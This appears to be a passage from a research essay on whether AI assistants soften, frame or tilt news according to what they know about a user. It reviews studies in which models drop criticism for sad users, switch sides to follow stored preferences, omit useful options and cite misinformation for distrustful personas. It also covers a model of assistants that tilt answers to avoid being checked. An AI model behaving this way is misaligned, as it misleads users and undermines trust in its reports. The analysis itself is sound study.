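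Language models may also favour threatening material when they summarise a story. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT retell stories, as in the game of telephone, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). Negative and threatening details survived better than other content, as they do when people retell stories. The model is old, so this is only weak evidence about the browsers of 2026.

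### Compared with a human editor

A summary can be calmer than its article and still interpret events more than a careful editor would. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared models' summaries of BBC articles with the one-sentence summaries that people wrote for the same articles. Its benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 summaries by 27 models. A summary counts as "framed" if its emphasis, omissions or wording favour one interpretation. In one example, a model wrote that South Africa had been "hit by a growing scandal", while the human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold there as burgers and sausages.

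Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and human experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed and in 16.3% of those they had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for these errors with the formula

framing rate = 0.778 × *f* + 0.163 × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the share that the models called framed. By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both figures. However, the experts checked only machine-written summaries, so the human figures assume that the voting models make the same errors on human writing.

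FIFO and the browser audit don't contradict each other. The browser audit compares summaries with full articles, many of them from partisan outlets, while FIFO compares summaries with terse BBC sentences. Framing can also make news look better or worse. The models FIFO tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may frame less.

Other research suggests that a calm tone depends on the task and on how developers train a model. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for faithful summaries of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. For the five commercial models, a judge (Gemini 3 Pro) labelled the summary with the article's leaning only 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most errors were towards the centre, though the judge tended to choose centrist labels. Kennedy and colleagues suggest cautious safety training as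 a possible cause, and the same caution might remove angry language too.

But cautious models can still make writing more emotional. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a 2026 study, found that when models revised people's essays, they increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%.

### When the assistant chooses the material

A browser summarises an article that the user has already opened, while a chatbot answering a question about the news also has to find its sources. Most audits of chatbots have measured accuracy and political balance rather than how alarming the answers are.

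*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The four best chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, though scores fell without the answer options. Over 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source. The chatbots also relied on noticeably different sources for the same events, so a user's choice of chatbot could affect how alarming the news looks.

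The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A worried user who remembers a death toll as higher than it was could therefore get an answer that builds on the mistake.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reports worse results in *Introducing NewsBench*. It collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots and scored them with AI judges calibrated against experts. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error, and almost a quarter failed a test of political neutrality. Some of the errors exaggerated bad news. Gemini, for example, put a rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67% when the approved average was about 22%. But these are selected examples, and Forum AI doesn't report whether errors were alarming more often than reassuring.

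Forum AI's 30% is closer to the browser audit's result than it looks, because Forum AI counted whole answers while Xia and colleagues counted sentences. The hand-checked browser summaries averaged about ten sentences, so if each sentence had an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, about 22% of summaries would contain at least one contradiction.

An assistant that chooses stories can make the news gloomier even if it summarizes each one calmly. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave three models 100 social media posts and asked them to recommend ten. When asked for engaging posts, all three models chose posts that were more negative than the pool, by 0.15 for Claude, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.03 for GPT-4o Mini on a scale from −1 to +1. When asked for informative posts, they chose posts that were slightly more positive than the pool.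 A company that asks an assistant for an engaging morning briefing might therefore get gloomier stories, even if the assistant softens the language.

### Softening for everyone is not a tilt

None of these studies varied what an assistant knew about its user. Xia and colleagues started a new conversation for every article, and Pagan and colleagues deliberately left out personalisation, so their results describe the answers given to a user the assistant knows nothing about. The browser results therefore show uniform softening, as far as such a design can show it, but they can neither confirm nor exclude a tilt.

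Suppose an article scores 6 on a ten-point scale of alarm, and two assistants each write a summary that scores 5 for a user without a profile. One might do the same for every user. The other might write summaries that score 6 for users whose profiles show they are gloomy and 4 for those whose profiles show they are hopeful, a difference of 2 points. An audit without user profiles would find a score of 5 for both.

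The differences between browsers aren't tilts either, because they come from the product and not from information about the reader. Someone who reads an angry article through Edge will probably get a calmer summary than someone who uses Comet. A person who reads mostly about crime will also see less fear removed than one who reads mostly about religion, but that is because they are asking about different events.

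Softening the news for everyone could be a form of catering, if most people approve of calmer answers and training has followed the average preference. The audit gives some reason to doubt that companies designed these summaries to hold attention, since 78% of highly engaging articles got less engaging summaries. Safety training and the summary format could explain the softening just as well, and Xia and colleagues say their audit can't identify the cause.

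### Correcting the press or hiding danger

A calmer summary is more accurate only if the article overstated the danger. Some articles probably do, because outlets have commercial reasons to print warnings, and negative headlines drew more clicks at Upworthy. But tone also conveys urgency, as Xia and colleagues point out, and a reader who gets a flat account of an approaching hurricane may not leave in time.

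The right amount of alarm also depends on what the summary is for. In PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), a researcher says he would want an assistant to stress a storm forecast when advising him on climbing, but wouldn't want a news summary to exaggerate threats.

The topic results are slightly reassuring. Negative articles about crime, guns and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were more likely than miscellaneous ones to get neutral summaries, but the fear in stories about crime and the Middle East mostly remained. One would expect this if the browsers removed heated language and kept the threat. But a summary can sound fearful and still leave out how likely the danger is or who faces it.

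A better test would compare readers' beliefs with what happened. Suppose articles lead readers to put the chance of serious harm at 40%, whether the true risk is 10% or 60%. A summariser that lowers every estimate to 25% cuts the error for the smaller risk from 30 points to 15, but raises it for the larger one from 20 points to 35. A summariser that distinguished between the two risks might lower the first estimate to 20% and raise the second to 50%. It would reduce average alarm by only 5 points instead of 15, so it would look less effective in an audit of tone, even though its readers would be much better informed.

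Researchers could run this test with old stories about storms, outbreaks or product recalls whose outcomes are on record but not widely known. One group would read the articles and another the summaries, and both would estimate the danger. If softening corrects exaggeration, the summary readers should judge false alarms more accurately than the article readers do, and real dangers at least as accurately.

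Studies of tone should include human readers, because a calmer text doesn't necessarily change what people think. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that AI edits to the surface language of partisan news strongly affected simulated readers but had no effect on human ones. Edits to the ideological framing made people more receptive to news from the other side.

Researchers could also check directly whether a summary conveys the right urgency. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) does this for AI-written health summaries, treating misplaced urgency and unfaithfulness to the record as separate failures. It uses partly synthetic data and an AI judge, and recommends review by clinicians before anyone relies on such a system. For news, researchers could list each article's facts about danger, such as who is at risk, how likely the harm is and what people can do about it, and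 count how many appear in the summary.

If the tests showed that assistants were hiding danger, developers might be able to fix this while keeping summaries short. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, found a way to preserve more of an article's moral framing without lowering the quality of the summary, though nobody has yet shown that it would also preserve warnings.

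## How answers change with what the assistant knows about the user

To find a tilt, researchers have to change only what an assistant knows about its user, which the audits of summaries didn't do. Several recent studies did, and they show that answers can change a good deal. But they measured which sources an assistant cited, whose side it took or how willing it was to criticise, not how alarming the news became.

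Assistants store a lot of information about some users, often without being asked. In April 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review published *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See*, which describes an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. The memories covered goals, intentions and beliefs as well as plain facts. According to the article, no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news and news sources.

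### One sentence of memory

Six months later, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested the effect on sources. The experiment used TRACE, software that lets a researcher change one part of an AI system, such as its memory, while holding the rest fixed. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all current in October 2026, answered five questions about the US midterm elections, including which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role.

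Each question came with ten search results, three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers and one that advanced a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The models could read any of the articles but couldn't search the live web. A memory could therefore affect how a model used the results, but not which results it got.

Hagar tested nine short memories and a control with no memory. The software placed the memory in a hidden message just before the question and gave the model no instructions about using it. Six models each answered five questions ten times under each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 answers. Every answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model and with the articles in the same order.

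| Memory about the user | What Hagar measured | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher among the first three citations | +33.0 points |
| Likes a centrist publisher | That publisher among the first three citations | +32.7 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | That publisher among the first three citations | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance of the first three citations | +0.125 |
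| Is a Democrat | Partisan balance of the first three citations | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Partisan balance of the first three citations | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |
| Is a college professor | Partisan balance of the first three citations | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Is a real estate broker | Partisan balance of the first three citations | −0.03 (not significant) |
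| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | Partisan balance of the first three citations | +0.013 (not significant) |

Partisan balance is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the total number cited. In a set of three, replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one raises the balance by about 0.67, so a change of 0.125 is about one such replacement in every five answers. Without any memory, all six models already leaned left in their first three citations, so there may have been less room for the Democratic memory to shift them further left.

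A memory that the user liked a publisher had by far the clearest effect. When the publisher was right-leaning, the share of answers citing it among the first three sources rose from 24% to 78% for two of the OpenAI models. The OpenAI models cited only about three of the ten articles in each answer, so the preferred publisher often replaced another source. The Anthropic models cited about seven and mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. Readers of the OpenAI answers would therefore be more likely to miss a source because of the memory.

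Claude Opus 5.5 accounts for 5 points of the 6.3-point rise in citations of misinformation. It cited the misinformation article in 24% of its answers without a memory and in 54% with the memory about distrust. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, but neither change was statistically significant. The three OpenAI models never cited the article.

Those citations were also not necessarily endorsements, because the count includes answers that criticised the article. Nearly all of the citations came after the first three sources. Besides distrust, the memory recorded that the user was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election, so a model might have cited a conspiracy article because it seemed relevant to that project.

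The houseplant memory was a control to test whether any personal detail at all would change the sources. It had no detectable effect on average across the six models, but results for individual models were noisier. Opus 5.5 moved 0.133 to the right with the houseplant memory, almost as far as the 0.173 it moved with the distrust memory. The averages are therefore more reliable than the results for any single model.

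Hagar's experiment shows that a sentence of memory can change which sources a reader sees first when the question and the evidence stay the same. The choice of whom to quote can tilt a report on jobs, so an assistant could make economic news sound worse to a user who likes a gloomy publication and better to one who likes a cheerful publication. But Hagar didn't measure the tone of the answers, and answers with different citations could still give the same impression. Commercial products also use longer memories and their own instructions, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

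### Stated and inferred preferences

A memory such as "The user likes to read Fox News" states the user's preference directly. With "The user works as a real estate broker," a model would have to infer the user's politics from the job, and then infer which publishers someone with those politics would like, to adjust its sources. Hagar chose professors and real estate brokers because they are among the most Democratic and most Republican occupations in the United States, respectively.

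The models showed no sign of guessing the user's politics. The memory that the user was a broker moved citations slightly to the left, while a political guess would have moved them to the right. The professor result is weaker evidence, because even telling the models outright that the user was a Democrat had barely changed their citations.

An assistant can still infer a user's preferences from better clues than their job. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between a chatbot and 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. Two models then wrote explanations of political topics with and without a participant's conversations in the context, and the participant rated how well each explanation reflected their views.

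The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, the ratings were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the model inferred the person's views incorrectly. This is one of the closest results to an assistant tilting the news to suit a user, since the participants hadn't asked for answers that reflected their politics. It also suggests that a taste for alarming news would be harder to infer, because it doesn't come up in conversation or have familiar labels as politics does.

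When a profile states a preference, models can follow it almost automatically. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with profiles covering ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and preferences. In one experiment, they reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The model's answer switched sides 94.8% of the time.

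Another of their tests seems to contradict this. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles of personal information. Only 5.5% of the cases depended on a specific profile, while 57.8% reflected a general tendency. The two findings are consistent if almost any profile makes a model more likely to take the user's side, and the preference indicates which side that is. An assistant might then start catering to a user's taste with only a rough idea of it.

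A stated preference isn't always permission to slant answers. Someone who once mentioned enjoying a sensational news site hasn't asked for that site's view of the job market, and may not know that the assistant stored the remark. The morning-briefing user, who had asked for only good news, was in a similar position when a later question about leaving a job got a hopeful answer. Hagar's memories recorded a preference but no instruction, and the models acted on the preference anyway.

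### Two tests on commercial chatbots

Hagar's design gains control by leaving out the commercial product. Two smaller tests did the reverse and used chatbots as the public gets them.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up three new ChatGPT accounts. Without naming a party, they gave one persona conservative positions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, gave another the liberal positions, and left a third blank. They supplied the positions through either ChatGPT's memory or "custom instructions", a settings box where users can describe themselves.

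ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated the statements of position up to ten times. When they instead discussed the reasons for a position, it stored a memory about abortion after eight messages. The memory was much more detailed than the original one-line statement and included the user's arguments. An assistant's record of a person can therefore depend on what they happened to discuss at length, and it could contain more from one anxious week than from years of calmer conversation.

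The researchers then asked eight questions that weren't directly about the four issues, and the answers varied with the politics ChatGPT could infer. The conservative persona's answers used "economy" and "local" more often, while the liberal persona's used "democracy" and "global" more often. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. Under custom instructions, the liberal persona's answers were the closest in wording to the blank persona's, so the conservative persona's answers were more visibly altered.

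This study is evidence of a change in emphasis, which is one way news can be slanted. But the study is small and qualitative, it tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ChatGPT's answers vary by chance even for the same user. A difference in vocabulary also doesn't necessarily make an answer more or less alarming. An account of the local economy or of global democracy could be either frightening or hopeful.

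*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, describes the second test, which compared what ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI told two invented users around the time of the COP30 climate conference. One user liked scientists, supported the Covid lockdowns and trusted mainstream media, while the other disliked scientists, doubted that Covid was real and preferred online influencers. Neither mentioned climate change before asking the same seven questions, one of which was whether to worry more about the climate or the economy.

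Meta AI gave the two users much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some well-known climate sceptics for the conspiratorial user to look into, but it also stated the scientific consensus and warned that scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. Grok's answers differed the most. It gave the conventional user reasonable climate information, but told the conspiratorial one that "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain" and suggested worrying about government overreach.

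Grok's answer made climate change look less alarming and climate policy look more alarming. For example, it included a claim that the UN's food agency had projected a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net-zero policies, but Global Witness couldn't find this projection. Alarm has to be measured separately for each danger, because a user can want alarming news about governments and comforting news about the climate.

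The test has clear limits. Global Witness campaigns on climate change, and it doesn't report repeating the conversations to see how much the answers varied by chance. The personas also announced their attitudes at the start of the chat, which is a much stronger cue than a memory from last month. A reader could detect Grok's apparently invented projection by looking for its source, so it isn't an example of undetectable tilt. Still, two of the three chatbots carried attitudes about Covid over to questions about climate. A job had revealed nothing useful about politics in Hagar's experiment, but an attitude to one scientific controversy is a better clue to an attitude to another.

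### When the assistant knows that the user is unhappy

Unlike these tests, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's mood on its own. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions.

Seven models first judged each post as an account by an unnamed person. Then they received the same text as a message from the user, with no request for a judgement. A third round added a note that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely, distressed, angry, happy, content or optimistic. Another model, GPT‑4.1, labelled the position each answer took. The researchers counted only a change of position as sycophancy, so a gentle tone alone did not count.

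The models withheld a lot of criticism from users even when the users expressed no mood. When a model had judged the narrator's behaviour wrong, it dropped that judgement in 27.7% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) once the narrator was the user. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. In one post, a juror hid that they knew the defendant and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when a stranger had done it, but told a sad user that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction at the outcome.

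Assistants dropped criticisms more often when given a note about the user's mood. A note about loneliness raised the share of dropped criticisms by 12.9 percentage points on average, a note about distress by 10.3 and a note about joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increase, 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

For judging tilt, the comparison between moods matters more than the comparison with no note. If a model drops 40% of its criticisms for a user whose mood it doesn't know, by these averages it would drop about 53% for a lonely user and 48% for a joyful one. Those two users differ by only about 5 points. Most of the increase comes with any mood, good or bad, so it looks more like softening for everyone whose feelings are on record than a response to unhappiness in particular.

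Opinions produced a different pattern. The models seldom switched from disagreeing with a user to agreeing. When they knew that the user was in a negative mood, they more often stopped taking a position, for example by moving to a broader, less contentious theme. Among the opinions GPT‑4o had disagreed with, a note that the user was angry raised the share on which it took no position by 63 points, and a note about distress raised it by 58 points. GPT‑4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 posts, so these increases represent 24 and 22 posts.

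A model that avoids disagreeing with a distressed user could withhold good news. Suppose the user writes that the economy is about to collapse, and the model would ordinarily reply that the evidence doesn't support this. If it instead talks about how uncertain times are hard on everybody, the answer is gentler but leaves the frightening belief uncorrected.

The models' responses also depended on how they learned about the user's mood. Claude hardly reacted to a background note, but when the user had said earlier in the conversation that they were distressed, the share of criticisms it left out was 16 points higher than when no mood was given. An audit that only edits stored memories could miss this effect.

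These results have two major limitations. Li and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, which the companies have since replaced. The models were also judging people's conduct and opinions rather than describing events. Someone who won't tell a sad friend that the friend behaved badly may still pass on a flood warning. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did make more factual errors with sad users, which suggests that a user's feelings can affect factual answers too, but those models had been specially trained.

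### Warmer answers that sometimes push back

Sympathy and agreement don't always increase together. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared answers that nine models wrote with and without a description of the user. The researchers assembled the descriptions at random from details such as age, education, employment and personality, so that no one type of user would dominate the results. A judge model decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised answer half the time.

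| How often the personalised answer showed more | Personal advice | Judging a conflict | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% | |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% | |
| Openness to the user's position | | | 70.4% |

The personalised answers were warmer and more hedged in both kinds of advice. But when people asked open questions about their lives, the personalised answers were much less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Kelley and Riedl think the models used personal details to diagnose the problem differently. In debates, where the user only agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, similar details made the models more open to the user's position.

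In a control with one of the models, Qwen3 235B, adding a neutral passage to the debates made no difference, but adding only demographic facts did, which showed that the extra text wasn't responsible. The models also seemed to respond to what a person would like. When a description suggested someone who wanted validation, the odds of a more open answer to a challenge were about 1.8 times as high. Nobody had told the models about this wish, so they apparently inferred this preference too, this time from personality.

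A message about the news can put the model in the role of adviser or debater. "Should I be worried about losing my job?" is a request for advice, and a model that challenges the framing might tell a gloomy user that the danger is smaller than they think and a hopeful user that it is larger. Their profiles would still lead to different answers, but each user would hear less of what they expected. "I'm certain there will be a recession, and you're wrong to doubt it" starts a debate, in which the model might give way. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of a model. The defending model didn't abandon its position more often when given a description of its opponent, but it did when the opponent's arguments drew on supposed personal experience.

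Jain and colleagues' results on advice are less encouraging. They also used conflicts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, and measured how often a model failed to point out any fault. Giving the model a memory profile summarizing a participant's real conversations raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Kelley and Riedl, however, found no change in how models assigned responsibility in such conflicts.

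The profiles may explain the difference. A random list of traits contains nothing the user has said, while a profile made from two weeks of conversation may give the model a flattering or sympathetic picture of a particular person. But the models also differed. GPT 5.1, the newest model Jain and colleagues tested, showed no significant change with either conversations or memory profiles. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so some of what looks like personalisation may be an effect of long conversations.

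### What a profile leaves out

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on omission, the kind of change readers are least able to notice. They combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice and pooled the suggestions from all the answers, which gave about 20 options for each request. A model marked the options that would be useful to each persona, and human annotators agreed with a sample of these choices 84% of the time. The researchers then counted how many of the useful options appeared in the answer each persona received.

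On average across the 13 models, answers included 81% of the useful options when written without a user profile and 43% when written with one. GPT‑5.4's share fell from 87% to 34%. Some omissions matched social stereotypes about the user's gender, age or physical health. The omitted options would have been useful to that particular user, although a shorter list isn't always worse, since a tailored answer might explain fewer options in more depth.

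The researchers also tried a simple remedy, asking the model to consider whether it needed the personal information before it answered. This largely stopped models from mentioning irrelevant personal details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 16% to 91% when it had both a profile and stored conversations. But its share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%, so most of the omissions remained.

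If the same thing happened with news, a user might see no reference to their worries or hopes and assume that they were reading what everyone else reads. However, leaving out the main event of a news story would be more noticeable than leaving one of 20 ideas for saving money out of an advice answer. The risk of an unnoticed omission is greater for secondary facts, such as the revision to September's payrolls.

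### Which way the answers lean

Research on mood suggests that an assistant that knows its user is sad would be more likely to comfort them than to alarm them. Assistants softened their judgements and evaded more often when they knew a user's mood was low, and in Kelley and Riedl's tests, personal details of all kinds brought more emotional validation. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding by Bardol that negative feelings in a user's message don't reliably produce negative answers. Models tended instead to rebound towards a neutral or positive tone.

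In two cases, the assistant had information about a user's beliefs, but the user had not expressed sadness. The answers moved towards confirming those beliefs, which made them more alarming. When Opus 5.5 was told about a user's suspicions, it cited more articles with claims such as an organised plot to steal elections through noncitizen voting. Grok gave a distrustful user more reasons to fear governments.

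A profile that recorded both a low mood and an expectation of recession could therefore lead an assistant either to comfort the user or to confirm the expectation. The evidence for the comforting response covers more models and more kinds of question, but it comes mostly from personal advice and opinions. The evidence for the confirming response is more limited, though closer to news. None of these studies tested which response is more likely when a profile gives grounds for both.

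No published study appears to have given an assistant the profiles of a pessimist and an optimist, asked for the same news and compared how alarming the two answers were. *Reporting Under Pressure* comes closest. It tests how models analyse data for users who push for a particular reading, including one more negative than the data support, and it scores changes in the factual claims separately from changes in tone. But the pressure in that study comes from the request itself. An assistant's memory that a user prefers bad news would be a weaker cue, and the user wouldn't know it was affecting the answer.

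## Whether users and competition would correct a tilt

The fifth premise of the argument is that users and competition don't correct a tilt. Users might correct one by checking answers, because a company loses trust when they catch its assistant slanting the news, but the effect depends on which answers they check.

### Checking every answer or only the surprising ones

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that advertises how well its assistant does in a subject such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on taxes. The company wants her to believe it is, because she will leave once she is convinced it isn't. In the model, the company gains nothing directly from agreeing with her.

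In the model, an assistant's reliability is a number β between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to its evidence rather than to what the user already expected. Suppose the user expects the economy to grow by 1% next year and the evidence points to 3%. An assistant with a β of 0.97 will answer 2.94%, while an honest one with a β of 0.3 will answer 1.6%. Reliable assistants therefore surprise people more, and an answer far from what the user expected makes an assistant look reliable.

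Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the assistant's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. Let *T* be the distance from her expectation to the best estimate, *r*(*T*) the distance the assistant reports, and *α* the chance that she checks the answer and learns the truth. The company chooses *r* in training to minimise its loss of reputation:

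*D*_KL + *D*₀ × E[*α*] + E[*α* × (*r*(*T*) − *T*)²] / (2*v*_H)

E means the average. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the assistant's answers and those of an assistant as reliable as advertised. *D*₀ is the average damage from a check on an honest answer, which occurs because a less reliable assistant's answers tend to be further from the truth. The last term is the extra damage when a check exposes a distortion, and it grows as *v*_H shrinks. *v*_H is the uncertainty that would remain with an assistant of the advertised quality.

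If the user checks the same share of all answers, the middle term doesn't depend on what the assistant says. The company can then gain by moving answers further from her expectation, so that they vary as much as a reliable assistant's would. The gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the damage from exposure grows with the square of its size, so the company always benefits from some exaggeration. If a user expects 1% growth and the assistant's best estimate is 2%, then with the two values of β above, the assistant will say 2.8% if she never checks, 2.19% if she checks a quarter of its answers, and 2.06% if she checks all of them.

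People may accept an answer that fits their expectations and check one that surprises them. This gives the company a reason to move answers toward what the user expects, since those answers are less likely to be checked. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer to a quarter for very surprising ones. The company's best policy there is to pull about 85% of answers toward the user's expectation and exaggerate the rest, which are the most surprising. In the newspaper model where readers want only accuracy, reputation alone was enough to produce agreement with readers' expectations, but that model's reports could only name one of two possibilities.

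Developers couldn't remove this incentive by training on something other than approval. It fades as the assistant becomes nearly as reliable as advertised. When the advertised reliability is very high, the incentive to tilt toward the user is stronger on subjects where more uncertainty remains after the assistant has seen the evidence. It is therefore probably stronger for questions about next year's job market than for questions about last month's payrolls.

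### A pessimist who checks only good news

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the user checks surprises in both directions. A pessimist who did this would look up news that was much worse than she feared as well as news that was better, and the assistant would soften the very bad news. The model gives a different result for a pessimist who checks only good news, though this is inferred from their formulas and they don't derive it themselves.

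Suppose she checks a quarter of the answers that are better than she expected and none of the others. With reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.3, *D*₀ is about 9.6, so the risk of a check makes a hopeful answer less attractive to the company by a factor of *e* to the power 9.6 × 0.25, or about 11. Without the last term of the loss, the company would want about 92% of answers to be gloomier than she expected, even though the assistant's honest estimates would be gloomier only half the time. The last term wouldn't do much to stop this, because she won't check an answer that has been moved from hopeful to gloomy. An optimist who checked only bad news would get the reverse, so the tilt between the two users would be very large.

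The size of the effect depends on how far the assistant's reliability falls below what is advertised. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the same calculation gives 51% gloomy answers, a tilt nobody would notice.

It also isn't obvious that people check surprising answers more. Cheng and Reshidi show that for a user who only wants an accurate estimate, a surprising answer is less worth checking, because it is more likely to have come from a reliable assistant. Checking surprising answers makes sense when more depends on them. A pessimist who plans to stay in her job can accept a gloomy forecast without changing her plans, but she would want to check a hopeful one before resigning. Cheng and Reshidi assume these checking habits and don't measure them.

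### Slanted advice that brought people closer together

Users who never check an answer may still allow for its slant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how slanted advice affects choices, using 1,510 American adults and 30 decisions that other economists had already studied. The decisions included dividing money between savings and an investment fund, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger, and judging a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation. Twenty-four of the 30 involved real payments.

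Each participant faced ten decisions. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The participant's opening message normally stated the leaning, as in "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount."

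| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot sided with the user, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than they did without any advice. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone, and the conversations closed roughly a fifth of it. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, though only ten of those results were at least marginally significant. One decision, about how much to pay for coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. Of 249 surveyed researchers, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic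 chatbot would push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its slant. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary conversation. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments or more objective facts. Participants also seem to have allowed for the slant. A user who knows that an assistant always adds a couple of arguments for her side can ignore that many and judge the rest. Only slant beyond what she is used to will then mislead her, which would explain why the more sycophantic version did worse. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits the idea that they had learned how much to discount. But the evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational.

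The comparison between the two chatbots is more relevant to tilt than the comparison with no chatbot. A gloomy reader may learn more from a tilted answer than from no answer, but still less than from an untilted one. Here, the added slant removed nearly all of the convergence.

### Why readers may not discount the news

Participants who had just received advice had to choose something, often for money, so they had a reason to weigh the arguments. Someone who reads in an AI assistant's answer that hiring has stalled usually doesn't have to do anything, so they may just remember the job market as bad and never ask what the answer left out.

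Users also have to learn to discount an assistant's slant. The participants didn't need quick feedback during the experiment, because many had used similar chatbots before. But people can learn how much an assistant slants its answers only if they sometimes find out what an unslanted answer would have been. With news, they rarely find out quickly, and if an answer's only fault is that it omitted a true fact, later events won't prove it false.

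The direction of the slant is also harder to guess. In the experiment, users stated a leaning and could see the chatbot support it. An assistant that relies on stored memories may instead be responding to a remark the user made months ago. A reader who doesn't think of herself as gloomy has no reason to assume the news is better than the assistant says. She might assume it is worse, if she has heard that chatbots always try to cheer people up.

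University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* distinguishes flattery from "opinion adaptation", in which a chatbot gradually changes its position to match the user's, and calls the second more subtle. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the underlying research, agreement without flattery increased trust. Stanford University (2026) reports that people rated sycophantic and other chatbots as equally objective. Being wary of compliments would therefore do little to protect users from a neutral-sounding summary that leaves out September's revised payrolls.

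Differences between users could make the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which better-informed people get less politically tilted advice, and distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. If the same holds outside politics, someone who writes "I'm sure a recession is coming. Tell me I'm wrong" would be at more risk from distortion than a contented optimist, and assistants would be least helpful in informing people who know little about the economy.

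### The assistants people choose

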